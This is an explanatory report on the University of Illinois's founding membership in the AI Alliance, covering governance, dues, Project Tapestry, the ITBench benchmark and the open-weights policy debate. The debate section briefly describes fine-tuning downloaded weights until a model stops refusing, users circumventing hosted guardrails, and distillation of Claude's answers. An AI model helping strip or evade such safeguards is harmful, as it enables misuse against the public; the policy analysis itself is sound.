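# The University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign as a founding member of the AI Alliance

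## How the university joined and what membership asked of it

The AI Alliance is a coalition of companies, universities, research agencies and non-profit organisations that promotes the open development of artificial intelligence. IBM and Meta launched it on 5 December 2023 and named the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign (UIUC) among its more than 50 founding members and collaborators. The Alliance had no settled form of governance at first. In June 2025 it reorganised as two linked non-profit bodies, and by 2026 it had more than 200 member organisations.

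UIUC joined through its Grainger College of Engineering, which already ran a research institute with IBM. The college explained at some length why it was joining but said very little about what it had agreed to do.

### The coalition at its launch

The founding list has 57 names, counting IBM and Meta. Eighteen are universities, half of them in the United States. The rest include chip makers (AMD, Intel, Cerebras), older technology companies (Dell, Oracle, Sony) and start-ups such as Stability AI and Hugging Face, which runs a public site for sharing AI models. NASA, the US National Science Foundation, the physics laboratory CERN and the Cleveland Clinic, a hospital system, are also on the list.

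In its launch announcement the AI Alliance sorted its members by what they contribute. Some make tools for testing models, some build the chips and cloud platforms that models run on, and some maintain software frameworks such as PyTorch. Others had released widely used models, among them Meta's Llama 2. The universities and science agencies were there as trainers of researchers and practitioners of open science. Together the members planned to start or extend projects with six objectives:

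- develop benchmarks, evaluation standards and a catalogue of vetted safety and security tools;
- advance open foundation models (large general-purpose models that others can adapt), including multilingual and scientific ones;
- widen the choice of AI hardware by improving the software that chips depend on;
- build AI skills around the world and support exploratory research by academics and students;
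- inform the public and policymakers about the benefits, risks and regulation of AI;
- encourage safe open development through new initiatives and events.

OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Anthropic and Amazon were not on the list of members. The trade press noticed at once, and ITPro titled its article *Meta and IBM launch new AI alliance, but where's Google and Microsoft?* In Fortune, *IBM, Meta, and more than 50 others launch alliance* (Weiss, 2023) described the coalition as an apparent attempt to challenge the perceived dominance of OpenAI, Microsoft, Google and Amazon. Darío Gil, who headed IBM's research lab, complained to Weiss that the past year's conversation had centred on "a very small number of institutions", and when asked which ones, he replied "You know who."

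These companies and the Alliance disagreed about how to release a model. A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, which determine its output. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, even if the developer has not published the training data and code. Open-source AI is a stricter standard that also requires the code and enough information about the training data to rebuild the system. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights private and offers the model only through its own service. According to Weiss, the large companies cited competition and safety as their reasons for keeping their models closed.

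The Alliance did not tie its members to any one of these standards. Nick Clegg, Meta's president of global affairs, said at the launch that the coalition would help people make progress "whether models are shared openly or not". In slides for a NASA workshop in March 2024, the AI Alliance (2024) listed four elements of openness in models and tools: the data processing pipelines, the weights, the tooling around the model and the best practices. It did not list the training data itself. The launch text did not oblige members to publish models or anything else.

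### Why Illinois joined

In its announcement, the Grainger College of Engineering traced the membership to its partnership with IBM. In 2021 the two had founded the IBM-Illinois Discovery Accelerator Institute, a $200 million investment, mostly from IBM, in cloud computing and AI, quantum computing, new materials and sustainability. The college wrote that about three months before the Alliance's launch, the partnership led to conversations about how to advocate for diversity and transparency in AI. The subjects included benchmarks and evaluation standards, AI hardware, and exploratory research.

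Those subjects match three of the Alliance's six objectives almost word for word. Whoever wrote the college's announcement seems likely to have worked from the launch text, though Illinois researchers may have helped to shape the programme in the autumn of 2023. In the same announcement, the dean speaks of using AI advances in ways that "prioritize safety, diversity, economic opportunity and benefits to all", a phrase that also appears in the Alliance's opening paragraph. The conversations with IBM probably took place, since the college had no reason to invent them, but it is not known what Illinois contributed to them.

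Rashid Bashir, the dean of the engineering college, gave its record as the main reason for joining. He cited decades of AI research and, in his statement for the launch text, three AI institutes with National Science Foundation funding. The college also reported $270 million in AI-related research expenditures since 2019. Deming Chen, a professor of electrical and computer engineering, called membership "a very natural fit" because the college was already doing AI work with IBM. He also said the field needed open foundation models, advanced testing and validation, benchmarks and regulatory policy.

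Paris Smaragdis, a computer scientist, gave the only reason specific to a public university. He said people were still recovering from the shock of how well tools like ChatGPT worked, and the public was uneasy about what would come next. UIUC is a land-grant institution, one of the American universities founded with grants of federal land and a duty to teach practical subjects. Smaragdis argued that this obliged it to educate the public and to improve protections as open technologies developed.

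The college expected joint research, an exchange of ideas among students, faculty and industry, and a role for its community in shaping the ethics of AI. It also planned to train students through the Alliance's educational programme and to help develop well-vetted tools for everyone to use, but it named no projects, dates or people for any of these plans.

The IBM institute is a useful comparison because its commitments are public. Bushman (2026), in *Pioneering IBM, Illinois partnership extended through 2031*, reported a five-year, $35 million renewal with new research programmes on AI platforms, on combining quantum computers with supercomputers, and on algorithms. The $200 million of 2021 was a total investment, and the two sums may not cover the same things. By the time of the renewal, over 90 Illinois faculty members and nearly 100 IBM researchers had taken part and produced more than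 230 publications and patents. Chen co-directs the institute with an IBM manager, and the university has committed more than $4 million in computing resources for its researchers. The article does not mention the AI Alliance.

It is also a little unclear whether the university or its engineering college joined. The Alliance listed the whole university as its member, but the Grainger College of Engineering made the announcement, and its dean spoke for Illinois at the launch. Nobody from UIUC's central administration appears in the Alliance's launch text or the college's announcement. Elsewhere, the presidents of Notre Dame and Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute spoke for their universities, while Berkeley entered only its College of Computing, Data Science, and Society. Grainger Engineering called itself "the only Illinois university to be involved in the AI Alliance". It is a college, but the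 claim holds for UIUC in December 2023, since the founding list has no other university from the state.

We also can't learn much about what the university did from the title of founding member. IBM and Meta listed "Founding Members and Collaborators" together without marking which were which. In the University at Buffalo's *UB joins AI Alliance* (2024), the director of its AI institute also called Buffalo a founding member, although it had joined in February 2024 in a batch of 28. Grainger Engineering did not use the term "founding member" in its announcement.

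### What members had to do

In its December 2023 launch text, the Alliance promised working groups, a governing board and a technical oversight committee. Gil told Weiss that the members had so far concentrated on building the coalition and agreeing on its aims, were still working out its governance, and might form an external non-profit. According to Techopedia's *AI Alliance*, new members would have flexibility in how much they collaborated and contributed.

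The best account of joining from inside a university comes from Dartmouth College, another founding member. In January 2024 its provost, David Kotz, told the student newspaper, The Dartmouth, that the Alliance's early work was to formalise the partnership. "What are the rights and responsibilities of every member of the group?" he asked in *Administrators, professors discuss Dartmouth's entry into AI Alliance*. Kotz had spoken for Dartmouth in the launch text a month earlier, so the college had already joined when he treated the terms of membership as an open question.

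Dartmouth also joined through IBM. Alexy Khrabrov, a former Dartmouth researcher who ran IBM's open-source science community, approached the engineering professor George Cybenko, and the administration then reviewed the invitation and judged it a good opportunity. Cybenko hoped for access to resources, because academic research "cannot compete" with companies on cost. Kotz wanted Dartmouth to be included in discussions with the technology industry. Neither described anything Dartmouth had to give in return. Illinois may have had clearer terms, given its closer relationship with IBM, but no published document suggests that it did.

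The AI Alliance started its first two working groups, on safety tools and on policy, in early 2024, when it also announced its next intake of members. In slides from March 2024, it told prospective participants that organisations would choose projects "based solely on their interest and priorities". On that wording, a member that found no project of interest did not have to join one.

The Alliance's help pages, in copies from December 2025 and January 2026, describe the membership terms after its 2025 reorganisation, so these terms can't be assumed to have applied in 2023. The Alliance charges nothing to join its charitable community body, but expects each member to contribute "time, talent, and assets" to at least one working group or project. *What are the criteria for an organization to be considered for membership?* lists money, skilled people, software and computing power as possible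 contributions, and states that an applicant should have the support of its executives before it applies.

Working groups meet regularly, and the Alliance expects members to attend. AI Alliance's *How are member organizations expected to contribute to the Alliance?* describes the central expectation only as a "general consensus" in favour of taking an active part in at least one focus area or project "and/or supporting the community". The Alliance sets no minimum hours there and no penalty for a member that does nothing.

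Joining the AI Alliance takes more effort than remaining a member. Membership is by invitation, as Louisiana State University's was in autumn 2024, according to Baton Rouge Business Report's *The elite AI Alliance has a new member*. An applicant meets an Alliance representative to discuss what it could contribute, then fills in a form stating its intended contribution, according to AI Alliance's *How does an organization apply for membership?*. The membership team consults the leaders of the focus areas, and the steering committee has five working days to object. UIUC joined two years before the date of these pages, and it is not public whether founding members had to file an application form.

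Only organisations can be members of the AI Alliance, but anyone can sign up for a working group or contribute code. A UIUC researcher could take part in an Alliance project even if the university had never joined, so a researcher's participation doesn't by itself show that the university decided to contribute.

UIUC and the Alliance have not published any agreement between them. There is also no public record of a payment, of staff assigned to Alliance work, or of computing time set aside for it. The college's announcement gives no sum and names no representative. On the published evidence, joining required only that the university state its support and lend its name. An unpublished agreement may exist, and some professors may have given a good deal of time.

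### Two bodies since 2025

On 20 June 2025 the AI Alliance (2025) announced that it had incorporated as two non-profit organisations of different types, both named after sections of the US tax code. The community body, a 501(c)(3) charity for research and education, manages scientific and open-source projects. The industry association, a 501(c)(6) trade association that promotes its members' common business interests, works on policy, standards and advocacy. The Alliance wanted the new structure so that it could raise substantial funds and run more and larger projects. It had more than 180 member organisations by then.

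Anthony Annunziata of IBM became founding co-chair of both boards, alongside an unnamed representative of Meta. The community board also included the data company BrightQuery, the web archive Common Crawl, the benchmarking group MLCommons and the Swiss university ETH Zurich. The association's board included Aitomatic, an industrial AI start-up, and the software company ServiceNow. A steering committee drawn from 20 member organisations, some of them universities, continued to oversee projects. The announcement does not name the 20, so it is unclear whether Illinois was one of them.

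The boards have since changed considerably. In April 2026 the AI Alliance's *Leadership* page still listed the seats for Meta and ETH Zurich as "To be announced". By August the Alliance had added the computer scientist Yann LeCun, who had left Meta and also advises Project Tapestry, the Alliance's plan for training open models jointly across institutions. Annunziata was then chairman of the community board and the only listed director of the association. In late November 2026 the Alliance no longer listed him on either board. It listed LeCun, Christopher Nguyen of Aitomatic, Rebecca Weiss of MLCommons, Greg Lindahl of Common Crawl and Jose Plehn of BrightQuery on the community board, and named nobody for the association. Neither founding company had anyone listed. LeCun is also a professor at New York University, but nobody from Illinois appears in any of these versions of the page.

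The association charges dues. In January 2026 the AI Alliance gave these annual rates for companies:

| Tier | Who it was for | Annual dues |
|---|---|---|
| Anchor | By invitation only | $75,000 |
| Large | 1,000 or more employees, or any major supporter | $50,000 |
| Medium | 100 to 999 employees, or a supporter | $15,000 |
| Small | 1 to 99 employees | $1,250 |

An anchor member got a seat on the programme steering committee and could lead a working group. Members that paid less could join every working group and see research early. Later in 2026 the association replaced these tiers with Platinum, Gold, Silver and Start-up/SMB (small and medium-sized businesses). AI Alliance's *A vibrant, competitive, open AI industry* lists the new tiers without prices. Platinum members have a seat on a policy steering committee, and Gold members can vote for it. The dues pay for policy work and advocacy,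 including some lobbying.

A university would normally join the AI Alliance's community body, which is free and which the Alliance describes as the one for charitable, educational and scientific purposes. The association is for commercial organisations, although its cheapest tier also admits "industry-aligned non-profits". Companies that pay to join the association automatically become community members, but community membership does not give a university a vote on the association's policy committee. There is no public evidence that UIUC belongs to the association, and so no reason to think it has paid for the Alliance's lobbying.

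It is unclear whether UIUC is still a member. The latest dated evidence from the university is *CS-DS-AI at UIUC* (Bashir, 2024), a set of slides from September 2024 in which the dean listed an "IBM Led open AI Alliance" among the campus's notable AI institutes and partnerships. A November 2026 copy of the AI Alliance's member page shows only four of more than 200 names. UIUC isn't among the four, but neither are IBM and Meta, so its absence isn't evidence that it left.

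### Partners outside the Alliance

Membership did not restrict whom the university could work with. Bashir listed the Amazon-Illinois Center on AI for Interactive Conversational Experiences on the same slide as the Alliance. Amazon was not a founding member of the Alliance, and Weiss had named it among the companies the coalition seemed to be challenging.

Illinois also joined a government body on AI safety within weeks of the Alliance's launch. The US AI Safety Institute Consortium, under the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), brought together more than 200 companies, universities and civil society groups to support safe and trustworthy AI. The Information and Intelligence Group, a research group led by Lav Varshney in the engineering college, became a provisional member on 8 February 2024 and announced its participation that May (Grainger College of Engineering, *Grainger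 Engineering's Information and Intelligence group announces participation*, 2024). NIST's February member list (2024) includes IBM and Hugging Face, as well as Google and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic had set up. Varshney said his group wanted to contribute to public policy and socially responsible AI, much as his colleagues had said of the Alliance two months before the group joined the consortium.

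IBM was similarly relaxed about exclusivity. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported in May that the company was emphasising partnerships with Anthropic and OpenAI, though it still had its own Granite models.

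## What the Alliance has built and what can be traced to Illinois

The AI Alliance asks its members to contribute through working groups and projects in six focus areas: skills and education, trust and safety, hardware, open models and data, policy, and applications and tools. Work on applications and tools now focuses mostly on AI agents, which are programs that use a language model to plan and carry out tasks with other software. Since 2023 the Alliance has mainly produced guides, software, benchmarks and policy statements. In April 2026 it began Project Tapestry, a much more ambitious attempt to train large models jointly across institutions.

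Few Illinois researchers appear in the Alliance's work. The clearest cases are two professors with projects in a research programme that the Alliance runs with IBM, and five researchers who wrote the ITBench benchmark with IBM staff.

### The projects and who runs them

The AI Alliance's *Open Agent Hub*, a catalogue of agent projects, lists "core" projects, which the Alliance owns and manages, and "supported" projects, each of which a member organisation owns and manages with collaborators. The member does not have to hand over its intellectual property or accept a committee's control, though the Alliance expects openness and a permissive licence. Anyone can contribute to either kind of project.

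In several areas, the Alliance's main output is a guide. It published an introduction to AI trust and safety in June 2024 and still lists it as a core project. The Alliance's *Our members are building the future of AI* lists two other guides as core projects. The hardware guide covers the software that runs AI on different chips, and the skills guide covers essential AI competencies. An academic forum within the Alliance runs a catalogue of resources for university teaching and research. Grainger Engineering had planned to train students through the Alliance's educational programme, but it has not published any course or material from that plan.

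Benchmarks for AI agents come in incompatible formats, so a developer has to write new code to connect an agent to each one. CUBE, a core project that the Alliance announced in April 2026, sets a common format so that each benchmark has to be adapted only once. The Alliance also published a blog post in October 2025 on GEO-Bench-2, which evaluates models for geographical data. On policy, the Alliance opposed California's SB 1047, a bill on the safety of the most capable models, and in November 2025 it urged New York's lawmakers to rethink a similar bill, the RAISE Act.

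By 2026 the Alliance had regrouped its projects under three headings: agents; open models and data; and safety, governance and education. Hardware no longer had its own heading, and the industry association had taken over policy.

IBM staff do a good deal of the Alliance's work, including on core projects. According to the AI Alliance, IBM and the start-up LastMile AI built one core project, an agent that researches companies or medical literature, on LastMile's existing software. The Alliance names Jonathan Bnayahu and Dean Wampler as the maintainers of its safety evaluation initiative and gives their affiliations as IBM Research and the Alliance. It also lists Docling, a tool for extracting text from documents, among its data projects, and IBM Research is the tool's principal developer. IBM's involvement makes Illinois's part harder to trace, because IBM is both the university's research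 partner and the Alliance's co-founder. A joint paper by IBM and Illinois authors could have come from either relationship.

### Project Tapestry

The AI Alliance launched Tapestry on 16 April 2026, arguing that a few companies decide how the most capable models are trained, even when they release the weights. Many countries and institutions want models they control, but few can afford to train a good one alone. Tapestry would let them share the work without pooling all their data.

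At a workshop in Paris that May, about 30 researchers and technical leaders agreed on an initial design. The AI Alliance's *Project Tapestry · Workshop Report* describes a repeating cycle:

1. Each participating site receives a copy of a shared base model.
2. The site trains its copy further on its own data and its own computers.
3. It sends back the changes to the model's weights and keeps the data.
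4. The consortium reviews the changes from all sites and merges them into a new version of the base model.
5. The sites receive the improved model and start again.

A site can also train its own version of the base model at any point to suit its language, laws or industry. The site owns that version and does not have to share it.

The simplest way to merge is to take an average. Suppose one weight in the base model is 0.50. Training at site A moves it to 0.60, and training at site B moves it to 0.52. The merged value is (0.60 + 0.52) / 2 = 0.56, and both sites continue from there. The same calculation applies to every one of the billions of weights in a large model. If site A had trained on three times as much data, the consortium could give its value three times the influence, and the result would be 0.58. Wampler, who co-leads the architecture, told the workshop that averaging would not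 be enough. He wanted a history of contributions, with maintainers who could review each site's update and undo it if necessary.

Even when partners keep their data local, a model's weights can reveal some of it, because models can memorise parts of their training data. The technical documentation for the AI Alliance's *Project Tapestry* lists a provisional work group to analyse such leaks. Partners can also choose to put less sensitive data into a central collection.

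The first results came on 1 September 2026. Four sites, including BharatGen in India, Monash University in Australia and a site in Virginia, trained and tuned shared models by exchanging only weights. According to the AI Alliance's *Project Tapestry*, halving the number of merges while holding total training constant made the result about a third worse. This is a drawback for a project with sites on different continents, because each merge sends a full set of updates over the network.

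Unequal hardware caused another problem. The Indian site had more computing power and a faster network than the Australian one, so it finished training on its data first and took in only a couple of its partner's updates. When one site lost its connection, though, the others kept training with the latest update they had.

The least encouraging result was that further training on culturally grounded data changed how a model answered surveys about values but did not significantly change how it behaved in open-ended use. In June the AI Alliance had reported progress in aligning models with Vietnamese culture, but it gave no test results to support that claim. The September finding suggests that survey answers alone would be poor evidence for it.

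Organisations with separate staff and hardware can evidently train a model together. It is not yet clear whether the result can match a model trained in one place. The next round of tests, planned for September to November 2026, was to use many sites instead of two. The Alliance also planned to train a small base model from scratch by the end of the year. It does not expect to attempt a frontier-scale model before summer 2027, and then only if it has the computing power, data and money.

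The University of Illinois is not among the named participants. The consortium for the first milestone consisted of BharatGen, Monash, Stony Brook University in New York, Aitomatic and Flower Labs, a company that makes software for this kind of training. OpenMined, Common Crawl and the mobile industry body GSMA were to join for the next milestone. No one from UIUC is among the 46 people the Alliance thanked for attending the Paris workshop in person or online. The closest connection is Rick Stevens of Argonne National Laboratory, which is in Illinois but is not part of the university.

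### Illinois researchers in the Alliance's programmes

The dean's 2024 slides show that the university considered itself affiliated with the Alliance, but not that it had produced anything. None of the project maintainers named above is from Illinois. Some Illinois researchers may still have attended working groups or contributed code under their own names.

The best evidence that Illinois took part comes from the AI Alliance's *NAIRR Deep Partnership Program*, which the Alliance announced in September 2025. NAIRR, the National AI Research Resource, is a US government pilot that gives researchers access to computing power, data and models. Under the programme, IBM and the Alliance offered to collaborate with selected academics on open-source cloud platforms, models and tools.

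Two of the selected projects have leaders from UIUC. Indranil Gupta's project is meant to make language-model agents more reliable by giving them "transaction semantics", a database term for rules under which a series of steps either completes or leaves no partial changes behind. Nam Sung Kim's project is on efficient memory offloading, which moves data from a processor's scarce fast memory to cheaper memory.

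The selection links Illinois faculty to a programme that carries the Alliance's name, but it is weaker evidence of what the university's membership achieved. IBM is also a partner in the programme, and the University of Chicago has a project despite not being a founding member of the Alliance. Founding membership was therefore not a condition of selection, though it may have helped Illinois researchers hear about the programme or apply. The selection shows that work was planned but is not evidence of results.

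### ITBench

ITBench is more substantial, and its results are public. It tests whether AI agents can do the jobs of people who keep a company's computer systems running. *ITBench* (Jha, Arora et al., 2025) covers site reliability (finding and repairing faults), security and compliance, and managing cloud costs. Five authors were from UIUC (Yinfang Chen, Jackson Clark, Xinbo Wu, Tianyin Xu and Lav Varshney), and the rest were from IBM. Varshney's research group had joined the US AI safety consortium a year earlier.

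A reliability scenario starts with a working application, such as a demonstration online shop. The benchmark then introduces a fault, such as a cache in the shop's recommendation service that keeps growing and uses up memory. Monitoring tools detect the symptoms and raise an alert, such as one for a high error rate. The agent has to work back from the alert to the cause. It can read logs and performance data, trace a request through the system, or run commands, and it uses each result to choose its next step until it decides to stop.

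ITBench scores diagnosis and repair separately. A diagnosis passes if the agent identifies the cause recorded in the answer key, and a repair passes if the alert clears. Another measure gives partial credit for a diagnosis close to the true cause in the network of connected services. Jha and colleagues released 11 of their first 94 scenarios with the paper and kept the rest for testing other people's agents.

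The final version, which Jha and colleagues presented at a machine learning conference in July 2025, had 102 scenarios. Agents solved 11.4% of the site reliability scenarios, 25.2% of those in security and compliance, and 25.8% of those in cost management, excluding a separate set of tasks on spotting unusual spending. The first version reported 13.8% for site reliability, which was the diagnosis rate of GPT-4o, the best model in the test. GPT-4o's repair rate was 11.4%, so the later figure probably counts repairs.

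GPT-4o diagnosed 36% of the easy reliability scenarios and 5% of the hard ones, and never repaired a hard one. It was also inconsistent, finding the cause in eight of ten attempts at one scenario and one of ten at another. The models date from 2024, so these figures are now of historical interest.

In May 2026, the testing firm Artificial Analysis and IBM launched *ITBench-AA*, a newer version of the benchmark with 59 site reliability tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 came first with 47%, just ahead of GPT-5.5. In more recent results from Artificial Analysis' *ITBench-AA Benchmark*, GPT-5.6 Sol leads with 56.2%, followed by Step 5 Preview with 55.6% and Gemini 3.8 Flash with 52.5%.

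The 11% and 56% scores come from different tests, so they can't be compared directly. In ITBench-AA, the agent examines saved records of an incident and lists the causes, but does not repair anything. The scoring also differs. An agent that misses any true cause gets zero for that attempt. If it finds them all, its score is the share of its listed causes that are correct. For example, an agent that lists both true causes of an incident and two incorrect ones gets 50%.

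| | ITBench (2025) | ITBench-AA (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 102 scenarios in three kinds of IT work | 59 site reliability tasks |
| What the agent works on | A live test system | Saved records of an incident |
| What it must do in site reliability | Diagnose and repair | Diagnose only |
| Best published site reliability result | 11.4% | 56.2% |

### Whose project ITBench is

ITBench does not appear among the Alliance's core projects or the main projects in its agent catalogue, although it would fit well there. The Alliance did promote it. Ruchi Mahindru, an IBM engineer and ITBench co-author, gave a talk on it at an event whose listing described the AI Alliance and invited readers to join the community. The Alliance may also have once treated ITBench as a supported project, but a member would still have been in charge of it.

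The project's own documents link it to IBM and the university. In their acknowledgements, Jha et al. thank colleagues at IBM and UIUC but do not mention the Alliance. The update log in IBM's *ITBench* (2025), the project's public code repository, credits students and staff from elsewhere, including Boston University, but not the Alliance. The announcement in IBM Research's *AI agents have the potential to revolutionize work* also leaves out the Alliance, but it is less useful as evidence because it leaves out UIUC too, which certainly took part.

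ITBench is therefore best described as an IBM-Illinois project that the Alliance publicised. The university's membership could still have contributed to it, since the first version appeared 14 months after the Alliance's launch and Illinois and IBM had discussed benchmarks, among other subjects, before joining. But Deming Chen told Grainger Engineering when the Alliance began that IBM and Illinois were already working together on AI. They did not need the Alliance, a coalition of more than 50 organisations, to write a paper together, and no other member supplied an author.

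Some of the older partnership's funding can also be traced to particular projects. *Funded Projects*, from NCSA, the university's supercomputing centre, includes a $266,625 project for 2025–2026 on hybrid cloud software, which IBM paid for through its joint institute with Illinois. No comparable payment from the Alliance to UIUC is public. The ITBench paper does not credit the joint institute by name, so it is safer to attribute the benchmark to the wider relationship between IBM and Illinois than to the institute's budget.

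There is no public example of Illinois researchers building something with an Alliance member other than IBM after meeting in a working group. The two NAIRR projects come closest, but they also involve IBM. Such a collaboration would make the case for the Alliance much stronger.

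## The Alliance's case for open models and the case for keeping them closed

The AI Alliance argues that people outside a few large companies should be able to download, study and change advanced AI models. Closed developers reply that nobody can take back a dangerous model once its weights are public. The two sides agree on more than they did in 2023. By August 2026 OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Amazon, all absent from the Alliance at its launch, had signed a public letter in favour of open weights. Anthropic did not sign, but it said it opposed a ban. The two sides still disagree mainly over whether developers should have to test a very capable model for dangers before releasing its weights.

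### The case for releasing weights

The Alliance's main argument is economic. In a March 2025 comment to the US government, the AI Alliance (2025) argued that a small business can adapt an open model for much less than the cost of training one. More firms can then build products on AI, customers get more choice, and closed developers face pressure to cut prices because they are competing with free models.

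The companies' open letter of July 2026, published as Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), puts more weight on control. An organisation that runs a model on its own computers keeps its data there, can adapt the model to its needs, and does not depend on one supplier. Such dependence affected Anthropic's customers in 2026, when the US government ordered the company to stop all foreign nationals from using two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Stratechery's *Anthropic’s Safety Superpower* quotes Anthropic's announcement that it had to disable both models for all customers to comply. At an Alliance event in New York, Kaushik Bhatta of the AI Alliance cited the Fable suspension as a reason for institutions to own their AI infrastructure. Project Tapestry, the Alliance's attempt at an open frontier model, follows from the same concern.

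The letter's signatories also argue for open models on safety grounds. Closed models can be stolen or misused, or can fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect, and when a society relies on only a few of them, each becomes a single point of failure. If the weights are public, many researchers can look for flaws and develop safeguards. Attackers already use advanced AI, so the signatories argue that defenders need comparable models to simulate attacks and find weaknesses first.

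As Nick Clegg's comment at the launch implied, members could support all this and still keep their own models closed, as Meta later did.

### The case for keeping weights private

A company that hosts its own model can watch for suspicious requests, block them and suspend accounts. It can also fix the model for every user at once. A developer loses these controls over any copy of the weights that someone downloads. The user can train that copy on examples of harmful requests and answers that comply with them until it stops refusing, and can do this on private hardware, where the developer can't see it.

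Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote in July 2026 that open models "potentially present a higher risk than closed models" because it is very hard to put guardrails on them or monitor their use, and because a developer can't withdraw released weights. The letter's signatories concede that the original developer loses control and that modified versions are difficult to trace or reverse.

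Hosting a model has the practical advantage that its developer can respond to misuse by changing the service. In October 2026, Anthropic reported industrial-scale attempts at distillation, in which Claude's answers were collected to train other models to copy its abilities. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) says the company responded by restricting users' ability to edit their conversation history, among other measures. A developer cannot make such a change to copies of a model that other people already hold.

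Safeguards on hosted models can also fail. Stratechery reports that users got around the guardrails on Anthropic's new models shortly after their release. The episode supports the case for open models, because the safeguards failed and customers lost a service they relied on, but it also supports the case for closed models, because Anthropic was able to switch them off.

Amodei also disputes the letter's claim that wide access helps defenders. He thinks attackers are at least as likely as defenders to gain more. In his example, from biology, a sufficiently capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with widely available materials, while developing and distributing a vaccine takes years even when it goes well. The letter's argument is stronger in cybersecurity, where a defender can sometimes fix a flaw within hours of finding it.

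Amodei does not want to ban open models. He calls those without dangerous capabilities "a public good" and proposes mandatory safety testing for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, with an exemption for weaker ones from start-ups and universities. *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* (Masnick, 2026) argues that the company would still ban whatever makes open models good, and notes that Anthropic has never released an open-weight model. Anthropic has a commercial interest in limiting free competitors, though Amodei denies that this is his aim. Nvidia, which put the letter together, has a commercial interest in promoting open models because it sells the chips they run on.

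### Marginal risk

An intermediate position is that policy should depend on marginal risk, the harm that releasing a model's weights adds beyond what people could already do with existing tools and models. If an attacker needs 100 hours to plan an intrusion with today's tools, and a newly released model reduces this to 90, the marginal risk comes from the ten hours saved. The model's ability to help with an intrusion is not enough to justify a restriction, since other tools can help too.

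The Alliance took this view in 2024, when the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the US Commerce Department, asked for comments on open-weight models. The Open Source Initiative's *Compelling responses to NTIA’s AI Open Model Weights RFC* summarises the Alliance's reply as a call for regulation shaped by independent research into how to assess marginal risk reliably. The NTIA's final report that year advised against restricting open weights "at this time". It recommended that the government collect and evaluate evidence and stay able to respond quickly to specific risks. The Alliance welcomed the report.

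One difficulty with marginal risk is that the baseline changes with each new release. If a second model cuts the attacker's time from 90 hours to 80, it also saves only ten hours compared with what was already available. A regulator could approve each release because it adds little risk, and still allow a large total increase. The NTIA's conclusion also concerned the models of 2024, which were much weaker than today's.

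The disagreement over timing is harder to resolve. The open letter calls for protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms". Amodei wants the evidence to come from tests before release, because the weights are already in circulation by the time harm occurs. His argument seems stronger for the most dangerous capabilities, where one failure could do great harm. But it is weaker in practice, because a US testing rule would not bind Chinese developers. Amodei accepts that testing would have to be global to be effective and would need China's agreement.

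### How far open models trail closed ones

Recent estimates put open models a few months behind closed ones. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) cites the research group Epoch AI, whose index of many benchmarks shows an average gap of about four months. Mozilla also made its own estimate from data on the length of tasks, measured by how long they take a human, that models can complete with a 50% success rate. AIAIAI.FYI's news digest *Open source* gives the range from Hugging Face's report for autumn 2026.

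| Estimate | What it measures | Lag of open models |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Average gap on an index of many benchmarks | About 4 months |
| Mozilla | Length of task a model can complete | About 4.4 months |
| Hugging Face | Open models against the closed frontier | 2 to 5 months |

Mozilla and Hugging Face both signed the open letter, and Hugging Face hosts open models for a living. Their figures agree with Epoch's, however.

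Mozilla calculates that the length of task closed models can handle doubles every 5.5 months, so a lag of 4.4 months means they can handle tasks about 1.74 times as long as open models can (2^(4.4/5.5)). If the best closed model completes 12-hour tasks half the time, the best open model has the same success rate on tasks of about seven hours. Open models' task length was doubling faster, every 3.9 months, so the gap would shrink if both trends lasted. Mozilla describes its method as a simplified reproduction, and such trends often change.

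The gap between open and closed models also varies by task. Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, scored 88.3 on a test of agents working in a computer terminal, while OpenAI's closed model Sol scored 88.8. In expert-graded professional work, Anthropic's Fable 5 led K3 by 92 Elo points, which corresponds to winning about 63% of head-to-head comparisons. On a test of finding several facts scattered through a very long text, Google's closed Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 89% and DeepSeek's open V4-Pro scored 41%. Model developers ran many of these tests themselves.

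Price matters as much as ability to the case for access. According to AIAIAI.FYI, a million tokens (pieces of words) of output cost $4.40 from the open model GLM-5.2 and $50 from Fable 5. Open models can be free to download, but a small firm or university department also needs expensive hardware to run a large one. The best model that Mozilla could fit on a single server scored ten points below the leader on a general index of ability, and the best that fitted on one graphics processor scored 23 points below. In a survey of developers by Mozilla and the research firm SlashData, 79% used open models and 71% used closed ones, but open models reached production 12 percentage points less often. The obstacle developers named most often was infrastructure or computing costs.

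If an open model will match a dangerous closed one in about four months, keeping the closed one private gives defenders that long to prepare. That may be enough time to fix a set of software flaws, but it is far too little to develop a vaccine.

### Whether open weights add to misuse

On 24 November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned of a marked rise since September in attacks by people using AI agents. CyberScoop, a cybersecurity news site, reported that the attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models or with illicitly resold access to models. Open weights therefore help some attackers, but keeping weights private does not stop criminals from using a model, since they can buy access through someone else's account.

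No one knows how many of these attacks would have happened without open models. Some attackers would presumably have paid for resold access to closed models, which costs more and can be detected and cut off by the provider. The agency found that the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent but not new in kind, and that good security practice would stop nearly all of them. On that evidence, the marginal risk in cybersecurity this autumn was mainly a larger number of ordinary attacks. This gives the Alliance's position some support but has little bearing on Amodei's fear about biology.

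Open releases are hard to withdraw. AIAIAI.FYI reports that the security company ThreatBook removed its open-source tool CyberStrikeAI from the code-sharing site GitHub after attackers had used it to automate break-ins. Independent copies are still online. A developer that regretted releasing a model's weights would have the same problem, although CyberStrikeAI is a software tool and not a model.

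Restricting American developers alone would probably achieve little. According to Mozilla, eight of the ten most-used models on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, had open weights in August 2026, and Chinese companies had built seven of those eight. OpenRouter handles only part of the world's traffic, but its figures suggest attackers would still have plenty of open models to use.

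### How much outsiders can check

Researchers who have a model's weights can test it as often as they like, examine its internal workings and see how further training changes it. But without the training data, or a good description of it, they will struggle to find out whether the developer used copyrighted books, whether someone planted harmful examples, or whether the training set included benchmark answers.

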